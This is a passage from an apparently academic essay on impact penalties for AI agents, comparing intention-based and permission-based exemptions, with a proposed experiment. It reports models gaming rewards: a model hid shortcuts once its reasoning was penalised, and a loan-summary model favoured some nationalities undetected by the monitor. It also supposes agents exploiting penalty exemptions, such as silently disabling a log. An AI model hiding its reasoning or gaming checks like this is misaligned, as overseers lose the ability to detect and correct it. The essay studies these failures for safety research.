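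A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can therefore learn something about why the agent acts. But the agent will usually have chosen an action before it announces it, which limits a monitor that waits for the announcement. The study covers one small model on a simple grid, and larger agents on longer tasks may behave differently.

### Why beliefs are hard to attribute

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why better instruments may not be enough. They treat a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its actions. Anyone who knows two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions can usually work out the third. For example, we can infer what a dog believes about unattended food from how it acts, because we know that it wants to eat. With a language model, researchers are often unsure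 of both the beliefs and the desires, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action.

Context makes this harder. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, a Google model, that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to talk Gemini out of this and concluded that its belief about itself had probably changed. When Gemini played a character in an obviously artificial scenario, it almost always dropped the character once they told it to stop role-playing. Telling a model that some outcome is guaranteed might therefore change its belief, start a role-play or have no effect, and it can be hard to tell which.

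In a conversation, a model's only actions are its statements. If two of them contradict each other, neither is obviously what the model believes. Agents with tools provide better evidence because their actions can contradict their statements. However, Smith and colleagues warn that behaviour outside the laboratory has many more possible explanations.

They also doubt that a belief always has exact contents. Someone who says she left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This is the closeness problem applied to beliefs. A designer may want to know whether an agent expected "the files to be gone" or "the colleague to lose her photographs", but there may be no fact that settles it.

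Attribution can still be useful. People often predict correctly what language models will do by talking about what the models think. But a penalty scores every action, including actions in unfamiliar situations, so it needs attributions that are reliable there too.

### Training on the evidence

A penalty also changes the agent it measures. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without properly doing the task. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

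Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) adds that this was a small run, not part of any production model, and that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less often. Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about 11% of them at the start and 36% at the end.

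A penalty on harmful means could go wrong in the same way if it relied on searching the agent's reasoning to identify those means. An agent that wrote "I will disable the log to save capacity" would lose points, but it could avoid the penalty by disabling the log without comment. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Designers can still read the reasoning to check on an agent, as long as what they find does not affect its reward.

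Smith and colleagues discuss a related case in which researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The researchers rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities and penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. The monitor did not detect this, but it is unclear whether the model planned to conceal anything or had merely learned to phrase summaries that way.

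Training could distort the behavioural test too. Suppose a penalty exempts whatever the test classifies as intended. An agent that deletes photographs to free disk space would gain by leaving them alone when someone has already made them unreadable, even if the disk is still full. The test would then classify the loss of photographs as intended, so the penalty would exempt it. If the penalty were instead higher for intended harm, the agent would gain by deleting the unreadable files even if it didn't need the space. In both cases, the agent's response to the test would no longer be evidence of why it deletes photographs in ordinary work.

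### Objective standards

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so rules that base liability on intention could let the companies that use these programs escape liability. They propose that the law instead apply objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible.

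The objective test of foreseeability, which is based on what a careful agent would have predicted, has clear advantages for an impact penalty. Nobody has to decode the agent's beliefs, and the agent gains nothing by hiding its plans. Under this test, the car that misreads speed limits counts as speeding, whatever it was trying to do.

Ignoring intentions discards information that helps to predict what an agent will do next. On the slippery road, the three simulated drivers were hard to tell apart because none of them had much influence over the crash. Designers who judged only that crash would treat the drivers alike, even though one of them would hit other pedestrians at every opportunity. Designers could recover much of this information by evaluating an agent's whole policy across many situations, as the intention quotient does. But they can't try every situation, and they can use a good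 guess about the agent's aims to choose which ones to try.

Objective standards also do poorly with attempts that usually fail, such as guessing a password, because the expected harm is tiny. A designer could forbid guessing passwords outright, but would then have to think of every such act in advance.

The larger problem is that an objective standard, like the tests for proximate cause, cannot exempt the task's intended result. Ayres and Balkin's approach is therefore suited to deciding which side effects the penalty should count. The exemption has to come from another source, most obviously the principal, who does have intentions and can answer questions about them.

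### Scoring both penalties on the same tasks

Researchers have tested methods for detecting intention on driving scenes and dialogues, and methods for detecting permission on office work. These results cannot show whether exempting intended effects or exempting authorised effects makes the better penalty. An experiment could compare the two by training copies of one agent on the same tasks with the same distance measure. One copy would have a plain penalty with no exemptions, a second would have a penalty that exempts effects the behavioural test classifies as intended, and a third would have a penalty that exempts effects the principal had authorised. People who did not know which penalty each copy had would judge which effects were acceptable.

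SABENCH would be a convenient starting point because its 201 office tasks already come with lists of authorised changes. The researchers would need to add tasks where the two exemptions give different results, and some where both are likely to fail.

| Effect of the agent's work | Intention-based penalty | Permission-based penalty |
|---|---|---|
| It deletes a colleague's appointment to free a meeting room | Exempt as a means | Counted |
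| Replying to a message also marks it as read | Counted | Exempt |
| A client who receives the requested email changes her travel plans | Counted | Counted unless someone thought to authorise it |

The intention-based penalty would take more computing. If each task had ten effects to check and the researchers ran the agent five times with each effect fixed, they would need 10,050 runs, plus 1,005 with nothing fixed. Checking every pair of effects, to catch agents that act for two reasons at once, would add 45,225 runs. The permission-based penalty would need few extra runs but more human time, since someone has to write the lists.

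The researchers should choose λ on separate tasks and apply the behavioural test before and after training. If more effects counted as intended after training but people's judgments of those effects had not changed, the agent would probably have learned to exploit the exemption. They should also check whether the agent under the permission-based penalty had begun to do harm that the lists did not cover. If the intention-based penalty was no better than the plain one, designers could stop using tests of intention to set rewards and use them only to inspect agents after training.
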